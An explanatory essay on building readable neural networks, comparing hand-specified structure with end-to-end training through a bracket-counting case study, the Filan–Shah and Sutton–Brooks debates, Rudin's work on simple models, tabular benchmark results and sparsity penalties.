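# Hand-specified structure and end-to-end learning in neural networks built to be interpretable

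## What can a designer fix in a network to make it readable?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, and its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers usually choose the network's layout and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights until the error is small. The trained network often works very well, but its builders usually cannot explain how it reaches its answers. Some researchers therefore design parts of the network by hand, so that they know in advance what those parts do. Others let training determine the weights but reward simple internal structure, and then study the structure that forms. Many designs fall between these two approaches.

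### Units, weights and training

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products to a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function, for example one that turns negative values into zero. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, the unit's output, or activation, is

a = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where σ stands for the simple function. Units sit in layers, and the activations of one layer feed the next. In a language model the inputs stand for pieces of text called tokens, and the last layer assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

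Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For next-token prediction the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token: a probability of 0.6 costs 0.51, and a probability of 0.99 costs 0.01. Calculus gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way,

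w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step, and repeats this over many examples. In end-to-end training one final error drives all the weights together, and nobody sets the intermediate steps. People specify how such models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put it. The outcome can be quite foreign to human habits. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recall a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) by way of Fourier transforms, a method that researchers worked out only in retrospect.

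Gradient descent is a convenient way to set a network's weights, but it isn't required. A network with given weights computes the same function however those weights were chosen, and *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026) starts from this fact. A designer can therefore intervene at any level, down to individual weights.

### Why trained units can be hard to read

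Reading a trained network one unit at a time works only sometimes. In 2015 and 2016, researchers who inspected language networks by hand found single units that tracked quotation marks, line length or brackets. But many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Polysemanticity also occurs in attention heads, the parts of a modern language model that move information from one position in the text to another. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that a network does not divide naturally into units, heads or layers.

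The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units, so the features overlap. A feature here is an internal pattern that corresponds to some concept and affects what the network does. A layer with two units can represent three features by giving each a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation of the first unit then depends on all three features, so that unit can't be interpreted on its own. The network can still recover a feature by measuring how far the activations point in its direction. If only the second feature is present, the reading for the first is −0.5, which a function that cuts off negative values turns into zero. If the second and third are both present, each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works well when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

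Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that polysemantic units can arise even when a network has enough units to give each feature its own, so finding such units does not prove that the network had too few. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to re-express a layer's activations using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the ordinary units in a language model's feed-forward layers form as sparse a basis as these features do. Some of the apparent difficulty of reading language models may therefore have come from the tools used to study them.

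### Explaining afterwards and building to be read

A sparse autoencoder is a post-hoc method, which means it is used to explain a network that was trained without regard to whether people could understand it. The alternative is to make the network interpretable by design. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a causal test. A method counts as interpretable by design if the components that people read lie on the path that produces the output, so that changing them directly changes the output.

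To make a network readable, a designer needs parts that people can read and that lie on the path to the answer. In an ordinary network, every unit that affects the answer is on the path, but people cannot read those units. A post-hoc explanation is often readable, but it is a separate approximation of what the network does, so it may not be faithful. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case where the gap was large. When researchers inserted the reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Post-hoc researchers can also get much closer to the real computation by intervening on the network's own parts and watching the output change, though according to the survey, such local findings are hard to assemble into an account of the whole network.

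Some networks send part of their information through readable components and the rest through an unlabelled side channel that preserves accuracy. In their survey, Gao and colleagues still class these hybrids as interpretable by design, though they acknowledge that the explanations match the computation less closely. That seems generous, since a reader who sees only the labelled part cannot tell how much of the answer came from the side channel. Barez and colleagues prefer to treat interpretability as a spectrum. The amount of structure that people supply also varies by degree.

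### From single weights to a general preference

The most a designer can fix is the weights themselves, which leaves nothing to train. This used to be impractical for all but small networks. In 2026 language models began writing weights for people, a practice called weight-space programming, and *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports a written network for the board game Go with about 1.5 million parameters (weights and biases). Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, gave models the source code of 20 unpublished families of games and asked for networks that could play them. When the models were free to design the network, 93% of the parameters they wrote were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Lehmann calls the results programs in network form, and they look very different from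 networks trained by gradient descent.

Written weights also seem easier to analyse than learned ones. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra could build, alter or analyse small networks by working with their weights. It passed all 448 test cases in which the weights alone determined the answer. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved learned weights, but most of those also depended on how a network behaves on real data that GPT-6 Astra could not see, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning.

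A designer can instead fix the algorithm and have software convert it into weights. KBANN, a system from 1994, turned logical rules into a network's layout and starting weights. Similarly, for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, a person can write the steps in a small programming language called RASP, and a compiler called Tracr works out weights that carry them out.

A designer fixes less by specifying only the modules and their jobs, and leaving training to determine how each module does its work. In a mixture-of-experts model, a routing component sends each input to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Some designers have assigned experts to particular languages or tasks. Dividing a network into modules does not by itself give the modules a meaning. Standard routers are designed to spread the load evenly, and an expert in such a model may have no job that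 a person could name.

Designers can also fix what certain units mean. They label a few quantities, train the corresponding units to match the labels, and leave the rest of the network unconstrained. A concept bottleneck is the strict version, in which the network must compute its prediction entirely from the labelled layer.

Further down the scale people determine only which parts connect to which. A neural additive model, for instance, computes

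F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

with a separate small network for each input. Nobody chooses the shape of f₁, but since f₁ sees only one input, anyone can plot it as a curve after training. The price is that inputs cannot interact unless the designer adds terms for pairs.

The least a designer can fix is a structural objective, a penalty or constraint in training that favours simple internals. The main example is sparsity, the preference for having most weights or most activations at zero. Designers who use it don't specify which connections should survive. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that, at a fixed model size, more zeros make a model less capable but easier to interpret.

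A designer who fixes the meaning of a unit has a label for it before training starts, but will find only concepts that somebody thought to name. Fixing connection patterns or sparsity constrains the network's structure without labelling its units. Barez and colleagues argue that this second approach may be better for safety when the concern is unforeseen failures, because the network can still learn features that nobody listed.

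Every network has some hand-specified structure. The designers of an ordinary transformer chose the number of layers, the attention heads that carry information between positions, and the feed-forward layers that work on each position separately. Designers can build quite specific guesses about the solution into such choices. For one part of the experiment, Lehmann fixed the architecture in advance and included a block that repeats 128 times per step, so that a network could spread information across a grid, as a maze solver must. People call a network "unrestricted" when its designers made these choices for performance and left each part's function to be learned in training.

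### The same task at five levels

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on Python code could close a list correctly. A flat list such as `[4, 7, 2, 9` should end with `]`, and a nested list such as `[[4, 7], [2, 9` should end with `]]`.

A programmer could write a counter by hand that starts at 0, adds 1 for each opening bracket, subtracts 1 for each closing one and ignores everything else. On the nested example, the count runs 1, 2, 1, 2. The rule predicts `]` if the final count is 1 and `]]` if it is 2. Nothing is trained, and people know every step beforehand, but unexpected input can still cause errors. A stray bracket inside a comment or a quoted string would make the count wrong, because the rule doesn't handle that case.

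**A network wired to count.** One unit is enough. Let it keep a running value h, updated at each token by

h(new) = U · h(old) + input

where the input is a for an opening bracket, b for a closing bracket and 0 for anything else. With a = 1, b = −1 and U = 1 this is exactly the programmer's counter, and a second unit that switches on when h exceeds 1.5 picks `]]`. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, proved that such a unit returns to zero on exactly those strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets if and only if b = −a and U = 1.

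The necessity half of the proof starts with `()`, after which the unit holds b + Ua. This must be zero, so b = −Ua. The unit must also hold zero after `(())` and after `()()`, and equating those two expressions leaves b − a = U(b − a). Either U = 1 or a = b. But a = b would force U = −1, and the unit would then also hold zero after `((`, which is unbalanced, so U must be 1. The unit ignores order and therefore wrongly accepts `)(`, but people know that too before they run anything.

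El-Naggar and colleagues then trained the same kind of unit, rather than setting it by hand, to tell whether a string had more opening than closing brackets. With the bias fixed at zero, units trained on 8-token strings were right every time at that length, 96.9% of the time at 20 tokens and 92.7% at 50. The learned values were close to the required ones but didn't match them, and small errors compound with each token. If U were 0.95, a bracket opened 20 tokens ago would count for only 0.36. People can still check such a network quickly, because they know from the theorem which numbers to look at.

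In a large network, the designer can reserve a single unit z for nesting depth. For every training text, the designer computes the true depth d at each position, adds the squared difference (z − d)² to the loss, and makes the final choice between `]` and `]]` depend on z alone. Before training, people know what z is supposed to mean and that the answer passes through it, but not how the earlier layers will compute the depth. After training, they have to check that z still equals the depth on lists longer or deeper than those in training, and that it holds no other information. For example, z could encode a second piece of information by being 2.1 on some lists of depth 2 and 1.9 on others, which researchers call leakage.

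**A network trained under a sparsity rule.** Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced nearly all weights to zero during training, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. They knew in advance that each unit would have few connections, but not whether any unit would track how deeply brackets were nested, or where it would be. They had to isolate the circuit, the small set of units and connections that does the task, and then interpret it, which took about a day of a researcher's time per circuit. The bracket circuit takes an average over the text, where a programmer would keep a count.

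**An unrestricted network.** In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied seven older language models, from GPT-2 to CodeLlama, on the same problem with round brackets. All seven always chose correctly between one closing bracket and two, but none contained anything resembling a single counter. CodeLlama has 1,024 attention heads and 131,072 feed-forward units. Of these, 27 heads and 852 units each favoured the right answer, when tested alone, at least 70% of the time for just one of the four bracket counts. One unit pushed towards a single bracket when its activation was negative and towards three or four when it was positive. Only one head was reliable for all four counts, and it did better alone than the whole model because less reliable parts outweighed it.

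Nobody planned that head or could have identified it before training. Rai and colleagues found it by testing components one at a time, and they tested only those that feed directly into the output. They did not explain how the head determines which brackets are still open.

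## What is lost when people specify the structure by hand?

In 2020 Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student studying how to make neural networks understandable, published an essay called "An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment". AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to act as people intend. Filan wanted developers to be able to inspect a trained network before using it, work out what algorithm it runs, and hold it back if that algorithm looked dangerous. He didn't favour any particular method for building an aligned system.

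This check needs a readable network. Filan suspected that a network designed by hand to be readable would be hard to make capable, and he took this to be the moral of Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on the history of AI. He preferred to regularise for transparency by training end to end with a structural objective, and hoped this would reduce performance little or not at all. He was encouraged by earlier findings that networks can still learn well when training may move their weights only within a small random subspace, and that many datasets allow many different models that perform about equally. One group had also trained networks that a small decision tree could imitate, which encouraged him too.

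### Two plans and a price

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he wanted more people to analyse networks but thought that understanding a large one mechanism by mechanism was too much to expect. He compared this to understanding a laptop. People designed laptops to be understandable and wrote good textbooks about the parts, but Shah still felt that he didn't understand one at that level, despite his long training in computer science. Another commenter objected that engineers do understand laptops, one component at a time, because they developed the design over many years and never had to explain a finished laptop from scratch.

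Shah then realized that the discussion had confused two plans. In the commenter's plan, developers build a few small, single-purpose modules, study them until they understand them, combine them into larger modules and repeat. Shah agreed that these developers would understand their network as well as a laptop company understands its product. But he thought they would be much less competitive, because they would have to develop modules one at a time while their rivals trained everything together.

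Shah had read a different plan in Filan's essay, where developers train a network end to end with a reward for modular structure. This keeps the benefits of learning, but developers must then make sense of a machine that nobody designed, like a laptop that "fell out of the sky" before anyone had built one. Shah also suggested combining the two approaches, with developers studying the modules of a moderately capable system and reusing them in a more capable one.

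Shah roughly estimated how far understanding lagged behind training. Training a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50. Researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years on understanding one image classifier, which at $250,000 a person-year comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. Shah noted that counting more of the costs of training would lower this ratio. Including the researchers' time would lower it by at most a factor of two, including the trial runs used to choose the training settings by at most another two, and including data collection by maybe ten. With all three reductions applied in full, the ratio is still 1,250.

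Filan agreed that even a hundredfold cost was probably too much. But he thought that estimates based on this early work ran too high, since researchers had learned from it what to look for, and a better theory of how effective cognition is structured would help them further. He also asked how the two costs grow. According to published scaling laws for language models, loss falls roughly as C^(−0.05) when the computing budget C is the limit, and as N^(−0.08) when the number of parameters N is. Equating the two gives

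C ∝ N^(0.08/0.05) = N^1.6

so the cost of training rises faster than the size of the network. Suppose the labour of understanding rises only in proportion to N. A network with 1,000 times as many parameters would then cost about 63,000 times as much to train and 1,000 times as much to understand, and Shah's ratio would fall from 50,000 to about 800. Shah found the exponent reasonable. He doubted that the labour would grow so slowly, because he didn't expect people to recognise a network's modules easily even where it had them.

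The sum estimates what it takes to read a network that people trained without specifying its structure. It doesn't include the loss that Shah expected when people specify the modules themselves. Neither Shah nor Filan estimated that loss, and Filan relied on Sutton for the claim that it would occur.

### Sutton's argument

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), bases his argument on the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Over the few years of a research project, the available computing power looks constant, and adding human knowledge of the problem is one of the few ways to improve results. Over a longer period, computing power grows enormously. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten. Methods that can turn extra computation into better results therefore perform best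 in the long run, and Sutton names two kinds that seem to do so without limit: search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning.

Sutton grants that researchers can in principle both build in knowledge by hand and develop general methods. In practice, he argues, each takes time from the other, and researchers grow attached to the approach they have invested in. Hand-built knowledge also complicates a system in ways that make it less suited to general methods. Finally, he argues that the world a system has to deal with is endlessly complex, so whatever people write down about space, objects or symmetry will leave most of it out. He concludes that designers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity.

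Sutton's evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 1997 a program that relied on massive, deep search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Search succeeded in Go 20 years later, in programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition sponsored in the 1970s by DARPA, the US defence research agency, entrants that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical systems built on hidden Markov models. Deep learning later replaced those systems. Early computer vision methods searched for edges, generalised cylinders or SIFT features, a hand-designed description of small image patches. Vision researchers have since discarded these for networks that learn their own features. Sutton argues that in every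 field built-in knowledge helped at first, then results levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning instead.

These cases support a claim about performance over decades. They bear less directly on whether people should specify a network's internals, because Sutton contrasts human knowledge with computation, and a method can use a lot of computation even if people wrote every step of it. In chess, the winning program of 1997 relied on search, and by Sutton's own account learning played little part in it. Such a search procedure is about as hand-specified as software gets, and one commenter under Filan's essay listed minimax, the textbook version, among the algorithms that people understand mechanistically. The approaches that lost out encoded human ideas about chess. Hidden Markov models are a mixed case, since people specify a chain of hidden states and training fills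 in the probabilities. Only Go, vision and later speech recognition are clear wins for learned internals.

Sutton also chose his cases to illustrate the point and didn't look for exceptions. People may lose nothing by writing in a rule that is short and that they know exactly. El-Naggar and colleagues' bracket counter with hand-set weights is exact for strings of any length, while the trained versions made more mistakes as the strings grew longer.

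The main objection came about a week later from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in *A Better Lesson* that successful networks are full of human choices that Sutton had overlooked. His first example was the convolutional network, the standard design for labelling images at the time. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across the whole image to detect the same pattern everywhere. People built this in because an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A layer that turns a 32 × 32 image into another 32 × 32 grid needs about a million weights (1,024 × 1,024) if each pair of positions has its own weight, but only nine if it uses a single 3 × 3 filter.

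Brooks added that people choose the architecture and the training regime, and that they put knowledge into the labels of enormous training sets. He called it sleight of hand to treat this as learning without human input. He also thought that networks performed worse where people had left something out. One network for self-driving cars read a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit. People know that stop signs are red, but the network had no built-in colour constancy, the ability to judge an object's real colour under changing light, and Brooks blamed this for the error. He also argued that the cost of data and electricity made ever-larger learned systems unsustainable, an argument that looks weaker now because developers have kept building them.

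Brooks was right about convolution, and Sutton had half conceded the point by writing that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". But convolution, the structure that survived in vision, builds in the assumption that a pattern can turn up anywhere in an image, whereas SIFT prescribed which patterns to look for. A reader of Brooks's post wrote that the trick is to encode knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, and admitted that it is not at all obvious how to do that.

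This is awkward for anyone who hopes hand-specified structure will make a network readable. Convolution makes a network easier to train, but people still have to work out what each filter means afterwards. Structure that names the parts in advance is closer to what the vision researchers abandoned. It is still unclear whether such structure must always lose. When the economist Brad DeLong (2025) republished Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, he accepted that scale had kept winning and asked for which set of problems this holds.

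### Additive models

Tables are a good place to look for the boundary, because researchers have tested readable and unreadable models side by side on many of them. Each row of a table is one case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column holds one measured quantity. A standard readable model for such data is the generalised additive model. The neural additive model is one kind, and the whole family has the same form,

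F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

with a constant f₀ and one curve for each column. If the model has to predict a probability, F usually stands for the logarithm of the odds.

Take four kinds of flat. A small flat far from the city centre rents for $600 a month, a small central one for $800, a large distant one for $900 and a large central one for $1,500. The best additive fit has f₀ = 950. Its size term f₁ is −250 for small flats and +250 for large ones, and its location term f₂ is −200 for distant flats and +200 for central ones. For the large central flat the model predicts

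950 + 250 + 200 = 1,400

and anyone can see how much of that came from size and how much from location. The explanation is exact, since the model does nothing except add these numbers.

The prediction is also $100 too low, and the other three are off by $100. More space adds $700 to the rent in the centre but only $300 outside it, and a sum of separate functions can't express that difference. A designer can fix this by adding a term for the pair, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), that equals +100 for small distant flats and large central ones and −100 for the other two kinds. People can still read a pair term as a contour plot. But 10 columns have 45 pairs and 1,000 columns have 499,500, so in practice a model includes only some of them.

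The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used model of this family. *InterpretML* (2019) describes free software that implements it. An EBM starts with flat curves and improves them one column at a time in many small steps, each correcting some of the remaining error. It then adds terms for the most useful pairs of columns.

Additive models can still be hard to interpret. According to Koike's *BAM* (2026), the pair terms that EBMs and similar models learn often have irregular contours and sharp local jumps that keep practitioners from interpreting them or comparing them with what experts know. Koike restricted every pair term to a single smooth bump, a lopsided two-dimensional Gaussian. On six datasets, the restricted model was about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and approached the accuracy of models with unrestricted pair terms. Making pair terms easier to interpret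 therefore seems to reduce accuracy slightly, even among additive models.

### Rudin and the many good models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has long argued that for many high-stakes decisions people give up nothing by using simple models instead of black boxes, which are models whose workings people can't follow. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. She denies only that the trade-off is inevitable, so examples of it on some tasks don't refute her.

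She explained how she came to this view in an August 2026 interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. Early in her career she worked with the power company Con Edison to predict weaknesses in New York's grid. The data included barely intelligible repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. Her black-box models recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the company's engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data. After the corrections, the simple models were far more accurate than the black boxes had been.

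The story shows that readable models have a real benefit, since experts can find errors in them. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because retraining the black boxes on the corrected data might have improved them too, and Rudin doesn't mention a comparison with retrained black boxes.

Rudin's general argument is that noisy data can't support a very complex model. In lending, criminal justice and much of medicine, chance plays a large part in the outcome. Suppose chance flips 30% of the outcomes. A model that would be right 95% of the time without noise now scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68%, and a simpler model that would be right 90% of the time scores 66%. The lead has shrunk from five points to two, and on 500 test cases the sampling error of each score is also about two points, so nobody could say with confidence which model is better. Rudin and her collaborators have proved several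 results showing that, under very general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy.

Dataset size also matters. With 50,000 test cases instead of 500, the sampling error in the example drops to about 0.2 points, and it is again clear which model is better. Text is noisy in this sense, since nobody can be certain of the next word in a novel, yet larger language models keep predicting it better because developers have enormous amounts of text to train them on. The argument from noise is most convincing where data are scarce, as they often are in medicine.

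Rudin connects noise to an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that many datasets allow a large number of equally good models. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film. For a class of models F, a loss L and a best model f*, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

or all the models whose loss is within a small margin ε of the best. Two lending models in the set might make equally good predictions, one mainly from income and the other mainly from payment history. A large set, Rudin argues, often contains some simple models, and people can also search it for models that meet other requirements, such as fairness. She adds a warning for anyone who reads a single model. A column that matters a great deal in one good model may not matter at all in another, so the model shows how it makes its own predictions and not which quantities are important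 in general.

Filan had cited the same effect as a reason for hope. Shah replied that the NBA, the American basketball league, has many players, but it doesn't follow that some of them are short. Filan pointed out that a player 1.60 metres tall had played there until 2001, but conceded the logical point. The existence of many good models suggests that some are simple but doesn't prove it, because how simple the simplest one is depends on the dataset.

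*Predictive Models Are Never Clean* (Recht, 2026) discusses a 2001 essay in which Breiman urged statisticians to rely less on models that assume a particular process generated the data. He recommended algorithmic models, which treat how the data arose as unknown, and thought they were more accurate even on smaller datasets.

Finding the simple members of a Rashomon set is a separate problem, and it gets harder as the class of models grows. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues changed the training procedure for image models with a concept bottleneck so that one run yields several equally accurate models that rely on different concepts. They did not try to list the whole set.

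### What readable models lose on tables

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which supports Rudin's view. To make the comparison fair, they searched widely for the best settings of every model, which took 68,500 runs. Several of the same researchers had already reached this conclusion with five additive models and six conventional ones, in work summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

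"No strict trade-off" means that choosing a readable model doesn't always reduce accuracy. A public leaderboard is more useful for seeing how much accuracy such a model loses on average and against the best competitor. *TabArena* (2025) introduced one that covers 51 datasets, and its maintainers keep adding new methods. They score methods with Elo ratings, which come from chess. As *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains, they fix the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one method beats the other on a dataset. A lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss. They also report the share of a method's error that would be removed by using the best method for each dataset, averaged over the datasets.

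*TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the October 2026 leaderboard, which has 99 entries. The table shows six of them. The first five are rated after tuning and averaging several versions of the model.

| Model | What people fix | Elo | Error the best method would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | A straight line for each column, added up | 988 | 33.8% |
| Random forest | An average of many decision trees | 1,173 | 22.7% |
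| EBM | A free curve for each column and some pairs, added up | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| NN-Torch, a conventional neural network | The layers | 1,271 | 19.2% |
| LightGBM | A sum of many decision trees, each correcting the last | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained network | The architecture and the pretraining | 1,957 | 4.4% |

The EBM performs about as well as the conventional neural network. The 17-point difference between them is well within the margin of error, and the ratings imply that the EBM would win on about 48% of datasets. It should beat the random forest, which is also a black box once it contains hundreds of trees, on about 61%. Most of the linear model's shortfall against the conventional network comes from fitting straight lines, not from adding up the features' effects, since an EBM also adds them up but fits curves and recovers nearly all of the loss. A single tuned EBM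 scores 1,220, so readers who want one additive model instead of an average of several lose little performance.

Based on their ratings, the EBM should beat LightGBM on about 29% of datasets. It should win about one time in three on the 38 classification datasets, where the model has to choose a category, but only about one time in nine on the 13 regression datasets, where it has to predict a number, though the ratings are uncertain with so few datasets. Rudin's examples of loans and criminal risk are mostly classification, where additive models do relatively better.

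The pretrained networks at the top of the leaderboard perform far better than the EBM, which should beat Kumo-Tabular on about one dataset in 60. Developers train these networks in advance on many tables, often artificial ones, and the finished network reads the rows of a new table and makes predictions without further training. In June 2025, when *TabArena* appeared, the best method for each dataset would have removed 14.4% of the EBM's error and 8.3% of LightGBM's. By October 2026 these figures had risen to 20.6% and 17.1% because stronger methods had joined the leaderboard. As late as June 2026, *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) described boosted decision trees such as LightGBM as generally better than deep networks on tables.

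This looks a lot like Sutton's pattern in another field. A carefully hand-chosen form stayed competitive for years, until a general learner with much more training overtook it. But Brooks could also cite this case as support. *TabAbax* builds on an earlier pretrained network and improves its regression rating by 336 points. Of those points, 228 came from changing the rules that generate the artificial training tables, with no change to the architecture. One change removed a step that had made the target values less smooth than real ones tend to be. People's knowledge of what tables are like went into the training data, where it improves accuracy but doesn't make anything inside the network easier to interpret.

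A designer who accepts the loss still has to choose a readable form. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were usually the best, and a dataset's properties could be used to predict which method would do well. For classification there was no stable ranking, and the measured properties gave no useful guidance. Methods that explicitly search for the sparsest structure took significantly longer to train, because finding a small model that fits well can be harder than finding a large one.

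### Images, speech and text

Shah wrote in 2020, with Rudin in mind, that people who promise both interpretability and accuracy turn out to be studying very low-dimensional, simple-looking tasks. He agreed with them about those tasks and thought people should use interpretable models there. He didn't expect models to achieve both in image classification or speech recognition, and he thought it even less likely for a general AI made of neural networks.

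The number of inputs gives him some support. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which form more than 11 billion pairs. But the main difficulty is probably that the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing alone, whereas each column in a table already means something. Somebody decided that age, income and blood pressure were worth recording, and an additive model starts from those choices. If the camera moves slightly to the left, pixel values change throughout the picture, but it still shows the same cat. An additive model of pixels would need a fixed curve for each position that converts brightness into a contribution to "cat", whatever the other pixels show, and no choice of curves can make that work well.

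Some of Rudin's projects go beyond simple tables. She said in SPIE's *Beyond the black box* (2024) that her laboratory builds interpretable neural networks to analyse brain recordings from critically ill patients and heart signals from wearable devices. Duke Magazine's *Beyond AI's Black Box* describes two medical tools from her group. One is 2HELPS2B, a score card that clinicians can read at a glance and that hospitals use to estimate the risk of seizures after a stroke or brain injury. It fits Shah's description of a simple task. The other, still in development at the time, diagnoses breast cancer by comparing a patient's scan with stored scans, and shows the radiologist which ones it used.

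The mammography tool partly answers Shah, because scans are high-dimensional and the radiologist can still check whether the matches make sense. But in designs of this type, people specify the final comparison, while a network may still have to learn what makes two scans alike. The radiologist can see which scans the tool matched but can't tell from the matches how it measured similarity.

In the 2026 interview with AIhub, Rudin set limits similar to Shah's. She has no objection to black boxes where errors matter little, as in advertising, or where a person corrects the output afterwards, as when software outlines organs in a medical image. She also said that researchers currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable, because they don't know what interpretability would mean for such models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she wrote with Chudi Zhong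 and others, had already listed disentangling a neural network, so that separate parts of it stand for separate concepts, as one of ten challenges for the field, whether or not people supply the concepts.

Shah and Filan also disagreed about which abilities would be hardest to understand. Shah expected people to have more trouble as systems moved from images to planning and general reasoning, and beyond human ability. Filan thought that recognising images might be the hardest case, because planning seemed much more likely to involve crisp algorithms that people can write down mathematically. Lehmann's 2026 experiment, in which language models turned the source code of games into working networks, fits Filan's guess, but the support is limited because those games came with complete written rules, and most of what people want from a general AI does not.

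An additive model with one term per word gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same score, because it adds the same three numbers. Terms for pairs of neighbouring words would separate these two sentences, but in longer texts the words that affect each other can be pages apart. A designer could do better by adding up meanings, such as who did what to whom, instead of words. But nobody has a complete list of those meanings to use as the model's inputs, and a network that learns them from text doesn't label them.

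## How can training be made to favour readable structure?

People who can't list a network's concepts in advance can still describe what a simple network looks like. It might have few connections, or fall into parts that barely affect each other. A structural objective expresses such a description as a number, and training then reduces that number along with the errors. Designers usually add it to the loss:

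total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The task loss is the usual measure of error, the penalty measures how far the network departs from the simple form, and people choose the strength λ. Many engineers use such a penalty without aiming for readability. For example, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights to keep them from growing too large.

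### What a penalty does to two weights

Take a network with only two weights and the task loss

(w₁ − 3)² + (w₂ − 0.4)²

Without a penalty, training sets w₁ to 3 and w₂ to 0.4, and the task loss is zero. w₂ matters much less than w₁, because setting w₂ to zero raises the loss to 0.16, while setting w₁ to zero raises it to 9.

The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, |w₁| + |w₂|. While w₁ is positive, the slope of the total loss with respect to w₁ is 2(w₁ − 3) + λ, which is zero at w₁ = 3 − λ/2. Similarly, w₂ settles at 0.4 − λ/2, shrinking as λ grows until it reaches zero, where it stays.

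| Strength λ | w₁ | w₂ | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 9.16 |

As the strength λ of the L1 penalty rises, both weights shrink. The less useful one reaches zero first, and eventually both do, so the network does nothing. The penalty pushes large and small weights towards zero equally hard, so it also shrinks w₁. At λ = 0.8, this unintended shrinkage accounts for half of the task loss.

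Weight decay behaves differently because its pull toward zero weakens in proportion as the weight shrinks. If the penalty is the sum of squares and λ is 1, both weights halve, to 1.5 and 0.2. Neither reaches zero, so weight decay doesn't remove connections.

The L0 penalty counts the nonzero weights, which is what people usually mean by "few connections". The task loss plus the penalty is 2λ if both weights are kept, λ + 0.16 if only the first is kept, and 9.16 if neither is. For any strength λ between 0.16 and 9, the best choice is therefore to keep w₁ at its full value of 3 and set w₂ to zero. The task loss is then 0.16, half of what it is under the L1 penalty at the strength that first removes w₂.

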